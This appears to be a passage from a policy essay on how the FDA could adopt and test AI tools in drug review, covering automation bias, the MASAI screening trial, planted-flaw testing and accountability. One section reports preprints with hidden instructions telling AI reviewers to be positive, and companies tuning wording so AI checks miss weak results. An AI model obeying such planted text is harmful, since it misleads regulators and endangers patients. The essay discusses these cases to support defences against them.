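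FDA reviewers have more time than these doctors had, and supervisors check their work. But the reviewers also have deadlines, which may already have led to some unsafe approvals. A more accurate tool could make automation bias worse, because someone who has seen 500 correct summaries is unlikely to read the next one with much suspicion.

An agency could ask reviewers to write down their own view before they see the AI's. It could also insert known errors into routine AI output and count how many of them reviewers catch. Airport security tests screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans. The FDA would have to tell reviewers about each planted error before it could affect a decision.

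### What the Swedish breast-screening trial proved

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to that system or to one in which AI first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. In the AI group, radiologists had 44% less reading to do and screening found 29% more cancers, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

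Those two results alone could not show that the system was safe. The extra cancers could have been slow-growing ones that would never have hurt anyone, and the AI could have led radiologists to miss dangerous ones. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if no further screening is due.

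Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The rate of interval cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or roughly 82 and 93 women. This difference could easily be chance, although AusDoc's headline says AI cut these cancers by 12%. The data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rise of up to 20%, so the AI system narrowly passed. It also found a larger share of the cancers present (80.5% against 73.8%) and raised no more false alarms.

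The trial is a good model because it measured harm as well as time saved, and set the acceptable limit on harm beforehand. It also used the AI only to choose which images needed a second radiologist, and at least one person still looked at every image. A drug regulator could similarly use AI to choose which parts of a review get a second full check. But it would struggle to run a trial that large, because even the FDA received only 157 original marketing applications in fiscal year 2025.

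### How a regulator could test its tools

In *Improving Regulator Capacity through Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Enlli Lewis, who works on regulatory policy at the health advocacy group 1Day Sooner, suggests first running AI on drug submissions that the FDA has already approved, comparing the AI-assisted reviews with the original human decisions, and publishing the results. This puts no patient at risk, and the agency has decades of files to use.

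Testing an AI tool on applications the FDA has already approved has two weaknesses. A tool that approved everything would agree with the FDA on every file, so the test must also include refused applications and drugs that the FDA later regretted approving. The outcomes may also be in the model's training data, since the FDA publishes its reviews of approved drugs and thousands of articles discuss Vioxx. A model that flags a heart risk in the Vioxx file may only be repeating what it learned in training.

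Xiong and colleagues checked for this by asking their questions without the label. One model, GPT-5.1, answered 52% of the two-section questions correctly without the label and 46% with it. Good guessing or odd grading may explain some of that, but a regulator could not treat such a score as evidence that the model had read the label carefully. Zubeldia and colleagues avoided the problem by using only papers that appeared after the models' training data ended.

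A regulator could combine these ideas in stages:

1. Run the tool on files that were never public, such as INDs and withdrawn applications. Refusals are less reliable for this, since the FDA began publishing many complete response letters in 2025.
2. Plant flaws of different severity in copies of those files, including omissions, and keep clean copies to measure false alarms. Give the same files to reviewers working alone, to AI alone and to reviewers using AI.
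3. Run the tool beside human reviewers on live applications, but keep its output sealed until they have finished. Independent experts then judge every disagreement without knowing which side was human.
4. If the tool does well, move on to the randomised rollout and second-team checks described earlier.

An AI tool can be tested on live applications, which can't be in its training data, with its output sealed from reviewers so that a bad tool can't affect a decision. But this doesn't test the people who would use it. Automation bias would appear only when reviewers see the output, so tests in which people and AI work together matter just as much.

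The rarest flaws are the hardest to test for. If a tool misses a fraction m of fatal flaws, the chance that it catches all of the flaws in n files is

(1 − m)ⁿ

If AI-assisted review misses 3% of fatal flaws, it still has about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of catching the flaw in every one of 100 flawed files, so a perfect score on that test doesn't rule out a 3% miss rate. As with rare side effects, ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 flawed files without a miss.

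If one in 20 real applications had a hidden fatal flaw, the FDA would see about eight a year and would need almost 40 years to collect the 300 needed for the test. Planted flaws make the test possible, but they may be easier or harder to find than real ones.

A tool doesn't have to be perfect if people miss fatal flaws too. But comparing the two takes even more files. Suppose people miss 5% of fatal flaws, and the agency wants to be confident that AI-assisted teams miss no more than 7%. It would need about 1,900 flawed files in each group, by a standard calculation. A regulator could therefore realistically rule out a large loss of safety for drug applications, but not a small one. There would be more files to compare for devices, because the FDA clears about 3,000 510(k)s a year.

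### Companies that write for the AI

Once companies know that AI reads their applications, they will write with it in mind. The crudest method is to hide instructions in the text. In 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 scientific preprints with hidden instructions for AI reviewers to be positive. An agency can defend against this fairly easily by stripping out hidden text, and a drug company caught hiding instructions would risk far more than an academic would.

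It is harder to stop a company from running its draft through similar AI tools and rewriting it until they flag no problems. Much of this rewriting would be good for everyone, since many of the flagged problems would be real mistakes. But a company could also learn which phrasing keeps the AI from flagging a weak result. Companies already hire former FDA staff to predict what reviewers will ask, but software lets them try thousands of versions overnight.

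A company trying to mislead an AI reviewer may do best by leaving something out, since every system in Litvak's test missed omissions. The FDA has an advantage over a journal reviewer because it often received the trial plan years earlier, with the IND. Ordinary software can list every measurement in the plan and check that each one appears in the results. Reviewers can also recalculate results from the patient data, which don't change when a company rewrites its text. Full human reviews of randomly chosen sections would catch some of what these checks miss, and would be more effective if the penalties were as severe as China's three-year ban on applications.

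### When both sides use similar models

Suppose a company's AI and the FDA's AI would each catch 70% of the errors in a draft on their own. If the errors one misses are independent of those the other misses, 9% get through both checks. If both miss exactly the same errors, 30% get through, and the FDA's check adds nothing.

Litvak's results fall between these extremes. If the systems' misses had been independent, together they would almost certainly have caught all 100 errors, but they missed seven. Pooling still raised the number caught from 71 to 93, so a second model from a different company is well worth adding. Asking several models to vote is less useful. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

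The FDA could therefore look into any serious problem, even if only one model raises it, though it would have to handle more false alarms. It could also have models check calculations by running code, rather than relying as much on reading. In the test by Zubeldia and colleagues, an AI agent that did this caught 91% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers, compared with 79% for the same model working from the text with similar instructions. Code that recalculates a result doesn't share a language model's reading errors, although the model can still write the wrong code.

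### Confidentiality and responsibility

Lewis also recommends strict access permissions for the FDA's data, and the agency needs to be as careful when testing AI tools as when using them every day. If unpublished files reach an AI company and end up in training data, the agency has broken confidentiality and ruined its test. To prevent this, it would have to run the tests on its own systems, which would make them hard for outsiders to verify. An outside auditor with legal access could check the method and publish the scores without releasing the files.

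When an AI-assisted review goes wrong, the official who signed the decision is formally responsible. American law makes it very difficult for patients to sue the FDA over a judgment to approve a drug, with or without AI, so the pressure on officials comes mostly from Congress, the press and the agency's own managers. Critics can reasonably worry that a signature will mean less if each official signs for three times as many applications and knows most of them only from summaries. Blaming reviewers for errors they had no time to find would also be unfair, and would give them a reason to avoid the tools or recheck everything.

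A better arrangement would make managers responsible for deciding which tasks the AI may do and how well it must perform, and reviewers responsible for the judgments they make themselves. The file should record what the AI did and what a person read. A company whose application is refused also needs reasons it can respond to, and being told that the model flagged the application isn't enough.

### Sorting tasks by the cost of a mistake

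*What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025), a study of AI that extracts trial data, proposes three levels of automation, depending on how complex and risky the task is. A similar approach would suit drug review.

| Task for AI | Cost of a mistake | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Find a known document or schedule a meeting | Lost time | Staff will usually notice |
| Copy trial results into tables | A wrong number that someone can compare with the source | A person checks the numbers that affect the decision |
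| Look for errors after a full human review | A false alarm, or an error that people had missed anyway | A limit on false alarms |
| Summarise safety data that nobody will read in full | A missed danger that may stay hidden for years | Large tests with planted flaws, then repeated human checks |
| Weigh benefits against harms | A harmful approval or a wrongly refused treatment | A person makes the judgment |

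The same tool can belong in different rows, depending on the question. If a reviewer asks it for a report they know exists, a failed search wastes a few minutes. If they ask whether any earlier study found liver damage and the tool misses one that did, patients could die. An AI check after human review is safe only if reviewers don't rely on it and read less carefully.

The FDA can start using AI now for tasks where mistakes do little harm or are easy to spot, but this may not add much capacity. If those tasks take up a quarter of reviewers' time and AI halves it, the same staff can review 14% more applications. Getting close to the 2.5-fold gain would require letting AI replace much of the reading, and the FDA has not published tests that would justify that.
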